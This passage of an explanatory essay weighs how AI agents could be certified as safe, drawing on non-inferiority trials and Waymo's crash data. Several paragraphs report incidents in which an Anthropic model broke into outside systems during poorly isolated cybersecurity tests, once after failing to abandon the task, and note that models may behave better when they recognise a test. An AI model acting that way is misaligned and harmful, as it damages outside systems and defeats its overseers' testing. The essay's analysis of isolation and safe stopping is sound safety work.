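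Evidence also goes out of date. The constancy assumption in non-inferiority trials can fail on the road as ordinary cars get better at avoiding crashes, and software changes faster than drugs. Waymo's figures pool all versions of its software. A new version that doubled the injury-crash rate would still be far safer than human drivers, so the pooled comparison could hide the decline. Analyzing the new version separately would give a good chance of detecting the decline after about 15 million miles, which would take weeks, since Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week. Anthropic has already followed Fable 5 with versions 5.1 and 5.2, and evidence about Fable 5 doesn't automatically apply to them.

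### Situations that nobody listed

State-by-state proof may not suit AI agents at all. The proof that a restricted policy does no harm assumes that an analyst can list the states, and that a treatment has the same average effect each time a patient reaches one of them. A dose of vasopressor can move a patient into a worse state, but that state will still be one of the AI Clinician's 750. An agent can write new software, open accounts and contact other people, and so create situations that nobody listed. Anthropic calls the range of conditions in which a model might misbehave "vast", and before the incidents it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

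Large amounts of ordinary use can't fill this gap. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four known incidents, which involved seven runs. That is about one run in 69 million, but few of the other transcripts would have put a model in a comparable situation, and harmful behaviour was common when Anthropic recreated such a situation. Unlike drugs, models may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

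Driving is open-ended too, but the evidence for driverless taxis is strong. They drive the same streets every day, and a car can do little except steer, brake and accelerate. An agent with a similarly narrow range of actions could be certified in much the same way. For example, if an agent only sorted invoices into fixed categories, a company could randomly assign invoices to the agent or to employees, check the results and correct any mistakes.

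For agents with broader powers, limiting what they can do is more promising than certifying them for every situation they might meet. An agent without a network connection can't attack an outside system, whether or not it realises that the system is real. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation can fail, as it did here, so the agent's own behaviour still matters. The agent also needs a safe way to stop. In the fourth incident, the model broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task and finding that it couldn't.
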